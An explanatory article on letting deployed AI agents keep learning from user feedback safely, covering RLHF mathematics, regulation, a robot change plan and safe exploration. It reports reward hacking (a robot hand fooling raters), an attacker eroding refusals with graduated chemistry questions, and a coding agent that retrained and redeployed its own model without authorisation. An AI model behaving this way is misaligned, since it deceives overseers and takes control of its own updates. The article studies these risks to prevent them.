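# Safe learning from human feedback after deployment

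## What it means for a deployed agent to keep learning from people

Safe learning from human feedback after deployment is the problem of letting an AI agent keep learning from its users without losing the properties for which its developer tested and released it. An agent is a program that acts, such as a coding assistant that edits files, a robot that moves an arm, or a chatbot that writes replies. Most agents learn only before release. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output), tests it and releases it, so people use the same model that was tested. Some developers keep training the agent while people are using it, on feedback such as thumbs up and thumbs down, corrections by hand, or records of which suggestions users kept.

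*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives two practical examples of why a deployed agent should keep learning. A coding assistant with frozen weights doesn't know about a software library released after its training, and it repeats a mistake even after the same person has corrected it a hundred times. But each update can change behaviour that somebody has already checked. And anyone whose reaction enters the training data teaches the agent, whether or not they mean to.

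### One turn of the loop

The underlying technique is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number that scores them (the reward), and shifts towards actions that score well. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: a policy π assigns a probability π(s, a) to each action a in each state s, and the probabilities for each state add up to one. For a chatbot or a coding assistant, the state is roughly the text so far, and the policy is the neural network that continues it.

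Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a faulty function. The assistant samples an edit from its policy and applies it. The programmer keeps half of the edit, deletes the rest and writes an irritated reply. The editor logs this, and another program converts it into reward, say +0.5 for the lines the programmer kept and −1 for the complaint. A training algorithm uses many thousands of such episodes to adjust the model's weights, making high-reward edits more likely and low-reward edits less likely. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model that the company can test, release or later restore. Once the company releases it, the next programmer reacts to an edit from a slightly different policy. Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a loop like this and can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving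 Composer through real-time RL*.

The agent's policy also determines what people can give feedback on. Nobody can rate an edit that the agent never proposed, so a habit it picks up early affects the feedback available for every later update.

In many systems people judge only a small part of what the agent does, because an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, too many for people to score in full. The usual remedy is a reward model, a second model that learns from a sample of human judgements to predict how people would rate a behaviour, and then scores the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system in which three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in a video game or a robot simulator and learned from predicted reward. A person compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds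 long, and picked the better one. The reward model was repeatedly retrained on all the choices so far, and the policy then learned from its updated predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

### What people give

Feedback comes in several forms that carry different information. A rating scores a single piece of behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats it as a function from a behaviour to a number, such as −1 or 1 for a thumbs down or up, or 1 to 10 on a scale. In a comparison, a person judges which of two or more behaviours is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts comparisons and rankings among the most common types, and some evidence favours comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent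 scores. On simulated robots, a reward model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, though neither had a steady advantage on Atari games.

A person corrects an agent by changing what it did, for example by rewriting a line of code it wrote or pushing a robot's arm onto another path. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies corrections as relative feedback, since a correction only makes sense in relation to the behaviour it replaces.

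Stopping the robot is a blunter form of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) treats the timing of a stop as a choice made by a person who can see the robot's planned path, and the learner looks for a reward function under which stopping at that moment makes sense. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cruder arrangement, in which an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. When it tries to step into the lava, the person blocks the move and gives it a reward of −200 or lower, which makes another attempt less likely. The agent receives no signal that a human intervened, so its data contain only the fact that it stayed where it was and the large penalty it received.

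Feedback can also be implicit, when a developer treats something people do for their own reasons as a sign of approval or disapproval. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, each of which may end in an accepted or rejected suggestion. No survey of paid raters comes near that volume. But the meaning of each sign is much less certain, since a programmer may reject a good edit because the plan changed.

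A lack of feedback is especially hard to interpret. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the agent skipped the update whenever the trainer gave no signal, because the trainer might be satisfied or might have stopped paying attention. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a chat agent that learned from users of an online community in 2000. Two of its keenest trainers gave less feedback as the agent came to match their preferences, and average reward fell during the experiment even though the agent was learning what these users liked.

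### From choices to a score

Comparisons need a further step, since "this one is better" is not a number. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If R₁ and R₂ are the rewards that the reward model predicts for two clips, each summed over the length of the clip, then the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

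If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, then P = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 will choose the first clip. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person picked the first clip and 1.31 if the person picked the second. People sometimes make mistakes, even on obvious cases, and under the plain formula one mistake on a pair ten points apart adds a penalty of about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that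 a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps that penalty at about 3.

The formula measures how reliably people choose one behaviour over another, but it has no term for how much is at stake. The gap in reward will therefore be large if nearly everyone prefers a tidier variable name, but small if raters split 60 to 40 over an edit that opens a security hole.

Next the policy has to learn from the scores, and here developers usually add a restraint. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as expected reward plus a regulariser, for instance a penalty on the divergence between the new policy and the one before training. The common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives

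$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}$$

Here r̂ is the reward model, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π_ref. Suppose the reference policy gives replies A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives A. With β = 0.5, always giving A scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 after the penalty, while giving A 88% of the time scores 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72, the highest possible score. The best policy therefore still gives B 12% of the time.

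When the learning loop never ends, the choice of reference policy matters a lot. Keeping the original release as π_ref limits how far the policy can move from it in total. If the developer instead resets π_ref to the latest checkpoint after every update, only the size of each update is limited, and the policy can still end up far from the original release after many updates.

### Reward hacking

The reward is a proxy for what people want, and an agent that optimises it will find the places where the two differ. Earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend is usually called reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues saw a clear case in the video game Pong. They trained one reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, and it captured only part of the true reward because the agent later reached situations that the early clips had not covered. The resulting agent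 sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. Casper and colleagues describe another case, in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for it, and the raters could not tell the difference.

No one in the second case gave careless feedback. A reward model learns from people's approval, which depends on what they can see, so a policy can earn more reward by looking good to them. The KL penalty discourages large departures from the reference policy, but it measures only the size of the change, so a modest but harmful shift can incur little penalty.

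Christiano and colleagues concluded from their work on Pong that people should keep giving feedback as the agent learns, so that they can notice new tricks and rate them poorly. That is a real argument for learning after release, but such learning conflicts with the wish for a fixed, tested product. Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this conflict.

### From two keys to live products

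Learning from live users is older than the current products. Over five months in 2000, Cobot received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people, through commands that included hugging and spanking it. TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, gave a trainer two keys, one for good and one for bad. The agent built a model of the trainer's reactions and took whichever action it predicted the trainer would like most. In Tetris it cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, when the learning methods it was compared with had cleared five or fewer, though some of them cleared hundreds of thousands after several thousand games. In 2017 MacGlashan and colleagues, having found that people's praise for an action depends on how the learner behaved before, used an algorithm named COACH to teach five behaviours to a physical robot. These systems all needed a person to attend closely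 to one agent. The reward model that Christiano and colleagues introduced the same year needed less of a person's attention. It taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took someone less than an hour to make. Developers of language models took up the method, and by 2023 Casper and colleagues described it as the central way of fine-tuning the leading models, mostly before release. Cursor's products then went back to learning from live users, on a far larger scale than Cobot.

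### Where the learning is kept

An agent can store what it learns in different places. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, divides continual learning (learning during use) into three levels. At the first level, a model adapts within a session because earlier turns stay in its context window, the text it can take in at once, and influence later answers until the session ends. At the second, the system writes to an external store, such as a memory file or a set of saved skills, and reads from it in later sessions without changing its weights. At the third, experience changes the model's weights or other parameters. A company can keep stored memories and weight changes separate for each user or pool them for everyone.

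The sections below are mainly about changed weights, but they also cover stored memory where it raises the same problem. This happens fairly often, since notes alone can change an agent a good deal. *Learning on the Job*, a July 2026 paper, describes an agent with frozen weights that turns feedback into short written insights and retrieves them later. The paper reports a success rate 1.6 times that of a baseline with a fixed store of documents when the agent gets only a one-bit verdict after each episode, and 2.6 times with corrections after the fact. The main practical difference between notes and weights is that an operator can delete a harmful note, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful pattern from a network's weights.

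Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary version releases and focus on systems that adapt continuously and by themselves. Cursor's loop falls between the two. It produces distinct checkpoints and tests each before release, so there is still a fixed version to examine, but the whole cycle, including testing, takes about five hours.

### Why a passed test lapses

A safety test produces evidence about one version of a model, so the evaluators' report describes what users will meet only while that version stays in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that a released checkpoint gathers benchmark results, a review by people who tried to break it, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, that evidence no longer describes the deployed model. The paper regards this loss of certification, rather than the expense of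 computing, as what limits learning in deployment.

Continued learning could also weaken safety behaviour in particular. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they acquire new ones, and a model's learned refusal to write malware is stored in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no barrier protects safety training from updates to other skills. Operators cannot simply rely on the monitors that watch a system in use, because developers calibrate those on the released version too. A monitor may then miss a failure that did not exist at release, or raise alarms over inputs that the system has since learned to handle. The keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same problem for alignment methods, many of which assume a single static base model.

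Old test results can still be useful after a model is updated. After one small update to an assistant's formatting habits, last week's malware test is probably still quite informative. The evidence weakens over time, but we don't know how fast. What is known comes largely from one-off training runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model that began to mention goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality, and experiments in which training on narrow misbehaviour produced misbehaviour in much broader contexts. These cases show that a narrow reward can shift behaviour that nobody was trying to change, but not how often that happens when a model learns from live users in small doses.

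Both ordinary use and deliberate steering can cause the harm. The Oxford Martin piece describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If the updates reward user satisfaction, the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often with all users. As an example of deliberate steering, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions, each chosen to weaken the model's refusals slightly.

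A deliberate attack and ordinary use could both produce an agent that answers questions it used to refuse, so its behaviour alone may not reveal the cause. The remedies differ, however. To counter an attacker, a developer can look for suspicious accounts or limit how much any one person can teach the agent. Those measures do little about ordinary use, where every piece of feedback may be honest and the fault lies in how the reward defines success. Partly for this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study both the released version of a learning system and how it might change with friendly or hostile users.

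## Deciding what may change after release

Before an agent receives any feedback, the developer has to decide where the agent will store what it learns, whether users share the result, how often and how far the agent may change, what no one may teach it, and who can start a training run. Some of these decisions are hard to reverse. For example, a company that has merged feedback from a million users into one set of weights can't later separate it by user.

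### Readable notes and opaque weights

The choice between stored notes and changed weights matters mainly because it affects whether updates are bounded and legible. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes these two properties. Updates are bounded if there is a limit to how far they can move the agent from the checkpoint that evaluators tested before release. They are legible if a person can read what the agent has learned. Notes tend to be legible and weights tend not to be, but either can be bounded or unbounded. A memory file with no size limit can be read line by line, but nobody will read forty thousand lines. A small add-on network with a cap on its output is opaque, but it can't move the agent very far from the tested checkpoint.

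Suppose a home robot has written a note saying that its user takes tea at four, and that it should ignore the kitchen smoke alarm because the alarm goes off for no reason. A reviewer who reads the note can delete the instruction about the alarm. If the robot had learned both through its weights, the reviewer would discover the problem only if someone thought to test the robot with a smoke alarm. Filters also work better on notes. A filter that inspects each piece of feedback separately may pass every step of a gradual attack. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that with stored text, the filter can inspect what the agent kept.

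Bounds limit what the developer has to test, which makes it possible to list the extreme cases before release. If feedback can move only six settings, each within a fixed range, there are 64 combinations of highest and lowest values. The developer can test all of them, plus a sample in between, and the results will still apply next year.

Notes can be unsafe even when people can read them. The model still has to interpret them, two notes that are harmless separately can cause problems together, and testers can't easily reproduce months of accumulated notes before release. Text is also very easy to copy, so a note that causes bad behavior can spread to other agents without anyone stealing weights.

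The case for changing weights anyway is that notes hold only what someone can put into words. Words don't capture well how firmly a robot should grip a wet glass, or a faint pattern in millions of accepted and rejected code suggestions. Notes also take up room in the context window each time the agent reads them. Steven Byrnes, quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, doubts that language models can do open-ended learning, by which he means inventing new fields, and further fields that build on those, without human input. He argues that if they can, they will need to change their weights, because centuries of new knowledge won't fit into a context window when nothing like it was in the training data. A coding assistant doesn't need open-ended learning to learn a new library.

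For most products, this is a reason to use notes first and update the weights only where notes have failed. It is easy to tell when notes have failed, because the agent makes the mistake even though the right note is in the file. Updating the weights when a note would have been enough is a mistake that shows up later, when someone wants a lesson removed and nobody can find it in the weights.

### One model or many, and how often

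A shared model learns from all its users, so rare situations come up often enough for it to learn from them, and testers have only one version to examine. But its mistakes also reach every user. If a tenth of users dislike confirming each deletion and complain more than the rest, a coding assistant may stop asking anyone to confirm. With a separate model for each user, that change would affect only the users whose feedback led to it. Separate models also suit differences in taste, which a shared model tends to average into behavior nobody asked for.

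If each user's copy of a model keeps learning after release, there are at least as many models as users, as Wilf-Townsend (2025) observes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, and an audit before release can't show what each will become. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose everyday use gradually teaches a specialised tool to discriminate illegally. The agent didn't mean to cause the change and has little ability to detect it. The laboratory that trained the underlying model had taken effective precautions, and a software company had adapted the model for insurers. It isn't obvious which of the three should be liable. Someone could monitor every user's copy, but that would reduce users' privacy.

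A workable compromise is to keep the shared weights fixed between tested releases and give each user a small, bounded store of preferences. The system is sharing too much if one group's habit appears in responses to people who never asked for it, and keeping users too separate if support staff can't reproduce a fault that a customer reports.

Frequent updates let the agent learn from reactions to its current behaviour instead of last month's. Several updates a day seem defensible for code suggestions that a programmer can reject with a keystroke. But the time harm takes to surface should limit how often the agent is updated. Suppose users need two weeks to notice that a coding assistant has started omitting security checks. With a release every five hours, 67 versions will have come out by then, and engineers will have to search them for the cause while the assistant keeps learning from code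 that contains the fault. With monthly releases, they would have one or two versions to examine.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a future in which companies keep their freely learning agents mostly in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can evaluate them. This approach seems right wherever mistakes do serious harm. But when releases are slow, people who have corrected the same error for a month stop correcting it, and the developer loses their feedback.

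### How far the model may move

Small losses in test results can add up across updates, just as small policy changes do when a developer keeps resetting the reference policy. Suppose an assistant refuses 99% of requests for malware, and its developer accepts any update that lowers that rate by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version. After a week with 33 updates, the rate could fall to 82.5% without any update breaking the rule. The developer should compare every version with the one that passed the original assessment, and replace that reference only after a full reassessment.

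Even a tight limit measured from the original release can protect the wrong things. Take a cap on the KL divergence. Let p be the probability that the released policy shows some particular behaviour, and q the probability under the updated policy. The divergence between the whole policies can't be smaller than the divergence on this one behaviour, so a cap of D implies

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} \le D$$

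With D = 0.05, a behaviour that appears in half of all replies can rise to 66% at most. But one that appears once in 10,000 replies can rise to about 1.3%, or once in 77 replies, which is 130 times as often. The cap therefore keeps common behaviours roughly in place but does little to stop a rare, possibly disastrous one from becoming much more frequent, though training won't necessarily have that effect.

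### Behaviours closed to feedback

A distance limit therefore needs to be paired with a list of behaviours that no feedback may change. Good candidates are behaviours whose value is poorly reflected in user approval. For example, people dislike confirmation requests, refusals and slow movement near their hands, partly because on most days nothing would have gone wrong without them. The list should also cover the means of oversight: the stop button, logs, monitors and training rules.

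Leaving behaviours that must stay fixed out of the reward isn't enough, because training on feedback about tidiness can still change what the system refuses to do. Where possible, the developer should control these behaviours outside the part of the system that learns. In a robot, for instance, a separate controller can cap the force of the arm whatever the policy outputs. Refusals can't be enforced by such a simple controller, so the developer has to discard feedback that bears on them and test each new version.

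Closing a behaviour to feedback also preserves its faults. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that turn camera images and written or spoken instructions into robot movements. It cites a benchmark on which leading agents did not reliably reject plainly hazardous instructions, such as putting bread on a stove and turning it on. If a manufacturer closed such an agent's handling of hazards to feedback, this defect would remain. Manufacturers therefore need another way to change closed behaviours, in which an engineer proposes a repair and an independent reviewer approves it.

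If the list of behaviors that feedback cannot change is too short, confirmations and refusals become less frequent over the months. If it is too long, users find that their corrections have no effect and eventually work around the agent, perhaps by taping over a sensor.

### Who may start a training run

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security firm Irregular, described a coding agent that was told only to fix an application's wrong answers. The agent retrained the model that powered both the application and itself, then deployed the new version.

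The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the deployment path. Each might be reasonable for some maintenance job, but together they let the agent change what every user received, which nobody had decided to permit. Training and deployment therefore need separate permissions, and no account, human or AI, should hold both. An agent can still identify the model as the problem and propose a fix. A named person then approves the training run, and somebody else approves the release after testing.

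The operator should use access rights to prevent the agent from retraining itself, because a written instruction leaves it able to do so. An automatic nightly retraining job can also be acceptable if a person has approved its data sources and the job can't release its own result. The clearest sign of a bad arrangement is a deployed version with no record of where it came from.

### What European law counts as a change

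In the European Union, whether an update to a high-risk AI system requires a new legal assessment depends largely on what the developer wrote down before release. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts its heavier duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and some AI components of regulated products such as medical devices. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before sale. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

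*Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, repeats the condition that the provider must have determined the changes in advance and the conformity assessment must have covered them. How precisely the provider must describe the changes is unsettled. A description such as "The robot will learn its users' preferences" would cover almost any change, which would leave an assessor with almost nothing specific to assess. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, treats the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines who bears the burden of reassessment later. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

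Some of Schnurr's cases are fairly clear. A retailer has probably made a substantial modification if it takes a tool for ranking job applicants, feeds it performance reviews, adds video analysis and uses it to decide promotions. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because the tool's use stays the same but its accuracy may shift between demographic groups.

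In another case, a vendor recalibrates a program that scores surgical risk, under a change control plan it declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification on its own. But another company's ward alarm uses those scores to set its thresholds, and it may now receive scores outside the range for which its maker validated it.

*Article 15* of the Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. A hiring tool creates such a loop if it retrains on which candidates got interviews, since recruiters mostly interview the candidates it ranked highly. Users who steadily reward flattery create a loop too, but it's doubtful whether flattery is a "biased output", so the requirement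 may not apply. The article also calls, where appropriate, for measures against data poisoning, the manipulation of training data.

Another recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest the same monitoring for general-purpose models that keep learning.

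Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption is hard to apply to learning systems. A product that went on sale earlier may never have been assessed under the Act, in which case its provider has no list of predetermined changes to help determine whether two years of learning amount to a significant change.

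A home-care robot may fall under different rules again. The European Union stopped most of the Act from applying directly to machinery and told the Commission to write equivalent health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's technical requirements, including the rule on feedback loops, but the list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 43(4), which contains the exemption for predetermined changes. If the manufacturer sells the robot to compensate for a disability, the robot may instead count as a medical device and so remain under the Act.

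### Medical devices and aircraft

US law has a more developed version of the predetermined change. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, and then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes and states whether they are made automatically or by hand, and whether they are the same on every device or vary by site or patient. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance and deliver the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. The manufacturer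 should not release an update that misses its criteria. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new submission.

So the guidance could allow a device that updates itself, but not open-ended learning whose results nobody can specify beforehand. But in 2019 the FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised until then typically had locked algorithms, which don't change with use. A plan built on acceptance tests also suits retraining in separate steps much better than learning from each patient during treatment.

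Aviation guidance is stricter. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers only models that learn offline and stay frozen after approval. This doesn't legally ban systems that learn in operation, but it leaves manufacturers without guidance on how to get them approved.

### A change plan for a home-care robot

The Tern is an invented robot that fetches objects, hands them over and gives reminders in 3,000 homes. Li and colleagues explain that homes are difficult because furniture gets moved, there are hot surfaces and sharp tools, and too much force in a handover matters more when the person is frail. The Tern's manufacturer might write the following plan before release. The numbers are invented, and a real manufacturer would have to justify each from trials.

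| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The robot fetches and hands over household objects of up to 1 kg and gives spoken reminders. Learning may not extend this to lifting people or giving medicines. |
| Reference version | The manufacturer compares every update with release 1.0 until another version passes a full assessment. |
| What one home may teach | Up to 100 written notes on routines, names and places, and three settings: driving speed (0.2 to 0.6 metres per second), handover height (70 to 110 cm) and offers of help (0 to 6 a day). The user can read, change and delete all of them. |
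| What all homes teach together | Grasping and choice of route. Engineers retrain a small add-on network and leave the base model frozen. |
| What no feedback may change | Limits on force and speed, the stop button, the spoken command "stop", refusal of hazardous tasks, the call for help after a fall, camera privacy, logs and this plan. |
| Teachers | The user, and up to two carers whom the user names. Visitors can stop the robot but not teach it. No home supplies more than 0.1% of the pooled data. |
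| Timing | A note or setting takes effect once the robot has read it back and the user has confirmed it. Pooled updates go out once a month at most. |
| Permissions | The head of learning starts a training run and the head of safety approves the release. Neither can do the other's part. Robots and coding agents cannot write to the weights or the release system. |
| Tests | Engineers repeat all safety tests from release 1.0, with notes from 200 consenting homes and the eight extreme combinations of the settings. If any closed behaviour does worse than in release 1.0, they reject the update and record why. |
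| Release | Fifty volunteer homes use the update for two weeks before the rest receive it. Every robot keeps the previous version, and the head of safety can restore it the same day. |
| Leaving the plan | A new purpose, sensor, base model or type of feedback requires a new assessment. |

The plan gives up some useful learning. The robot will never learn to drive at 0.8 metres per second, however often a user asks. In exchange, the manufacturer can test the range of speeds before release, and a carer who finds the robot too fast can see the setting and change it. Grasping goes into the weights because people can't write down how to do it, and one home won't produce enough failed grasps to learn from.

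The line about notes from 200 homes guards against the problem in Schnurr's hospital, where an update that was harmless on its own disrupted a system that relied on it. A household may have written "hold the mug until I pull" when the robot's grip was weak. If a pooled update then strengthens the grip, a robot following that note could leave a frail person tugging at a mug of hot tea. The note and the update would each pass a separate review, so the engineers have to test them together.

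## Keeping actions within limits while the agent learns

The Tern's change plan limits what the robot may learn, but the robot also has to act while it learns, and some of its actions will be new. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it or a similar one. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that has to drive off a cliff before it learns not to. Researchers call this problem safe exploration.

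Rare mistakes add up quickly across a fleet. Suppose a home robot chooses ten actions a second, one action in a thousand is an experiment, and one experiment in a thousand hurts somebody or breaks something. One robot then causes harm about once every 28 hours of activity, and 3,000 robots running at once cause harm 108 times an hour. Switching off deliberate experiments helps, but every update to the policy can still produce actions nobody has seen before.

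Rahtz and colleagues note that most research only aims to make violations less frequent. Preventing every violation is much harder, and the first method below shows why.

### A person who blocks actions, then a model that takes over

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried the most direct remedy, having a person watch every action and block the bad ones. They define a catastrophic action as one the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training.

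In their experiments, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game for about four hours. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each situation, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained a classifier, the blocker, on these records to imitate the person's decisions. When the game resumed at full speed, the blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play.

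Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, avoid shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and avoid losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight broke each rule more than ten thousand times. With the blocker, agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agent still died, but the rate fell from once every 200 frames to once every 10,000.

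A player can avoid all three outcomes at the last moment. This kind of blocker is much less useful when the fatal mistake comes long before the harm, as when a car enters an icy bend too fast.

A blocker's value depends on its miss rate, the share of attempted catastrophic actions that it lets through. Suppose an agent takes 1,000,000 steps and attempts a catastrophic action once per 1,000 steps, or 1,000 times in total. A blocker that misses 1% of these attempts lets through about 10 catastrophes. Expecting fewer than one requires a miss rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, and a 99% chance of none requires a miss rate of about 0.001%.

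Showing that a blocker is this good also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 catastrophic attempts without a single miss. The Pong blocker learned from 120 examples of catastrophes, and a perfect score on a test of that size would only show that the miss rate was below about 2.5%. The developer can lower the miss rate by blocking anything slightly suspicious, but this also blocks harmless actions. If the blocker stops 2% of harmless actions, the agent in the example loses about 20,000 of them.

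These estimates assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test, and in Road Runner they didn't. A player who dies at the right moment in that game can repeat part of the first level and earn more points than on the second. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it instead. The blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger in such an unusual position, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes among the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

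Whenever causing a catastrophe increases an agent's reward, trial and error trains the agent to find catastrophic actions that the blocker fails to stop. A blocker that works well on an agent that isn't rewarded for catastrophes may do much worse once the reward changes to favor them.

### Why the agent forgot

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the penalties would eventually make the blocker unnecessary. Their agent received the same penalties, but nobody blocked its actions after the first phase. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate never settled at zero.

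Saunders and colleagues explain the cause in a short 2018 version of the paper. Once an agent avoids a dangerous action, its new experience contains no examples of that action, so later training can overwrite what it learned. Eventually the agent tries the action again, receives the penalty and relearns what it had forgotten. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

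They also tested whether the agent attempted catastrophes because it chose actions at random. With learning switched on, it attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode, and this rose to 0.079 when it always chose its most probable action. With learning switched off, the rate fell to 0.003, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing at random. This suggests that continued learning is the main cause, so an agent that never stops learning needs the blocker permanently. Engineers shouldn't retrain the blocker only on the agent's recent behaviour, or it will forget in the same way.

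The labour needed to build a blocker depends on how often the agent misbehaves. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as the time per label, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once per 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A released product also misbehaves rarely, because its developer has already trained it to behave well, so it makes sense to build the blocker before release, from an early and clumsy version of the agent, or to produce dangerous examples on purpose.

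### Giving harm a budget

A developer can also build a safety limit into the learning problem. A simple way is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent exceeds the limit, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty in advance. If the penalty is too small, the agent keeps exceeding the limit, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to do very little.

A constrained Markov decision process avoids this choice by counting harm separately and setting a budget for it. The ordinary Markov decision process is the standard description of a learning problem, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version, as Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, define it, adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit c_max. The agent should solve

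$$\max_\pi J^r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^c(\pi) \le c_{\max}, \qquad J^f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here Jʳ is the total reward that policy π receives on average, and Jᶜ is the total cost it incurs. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

The usual way to solve this is to turn the budget back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, and let the algorithm find the right price:

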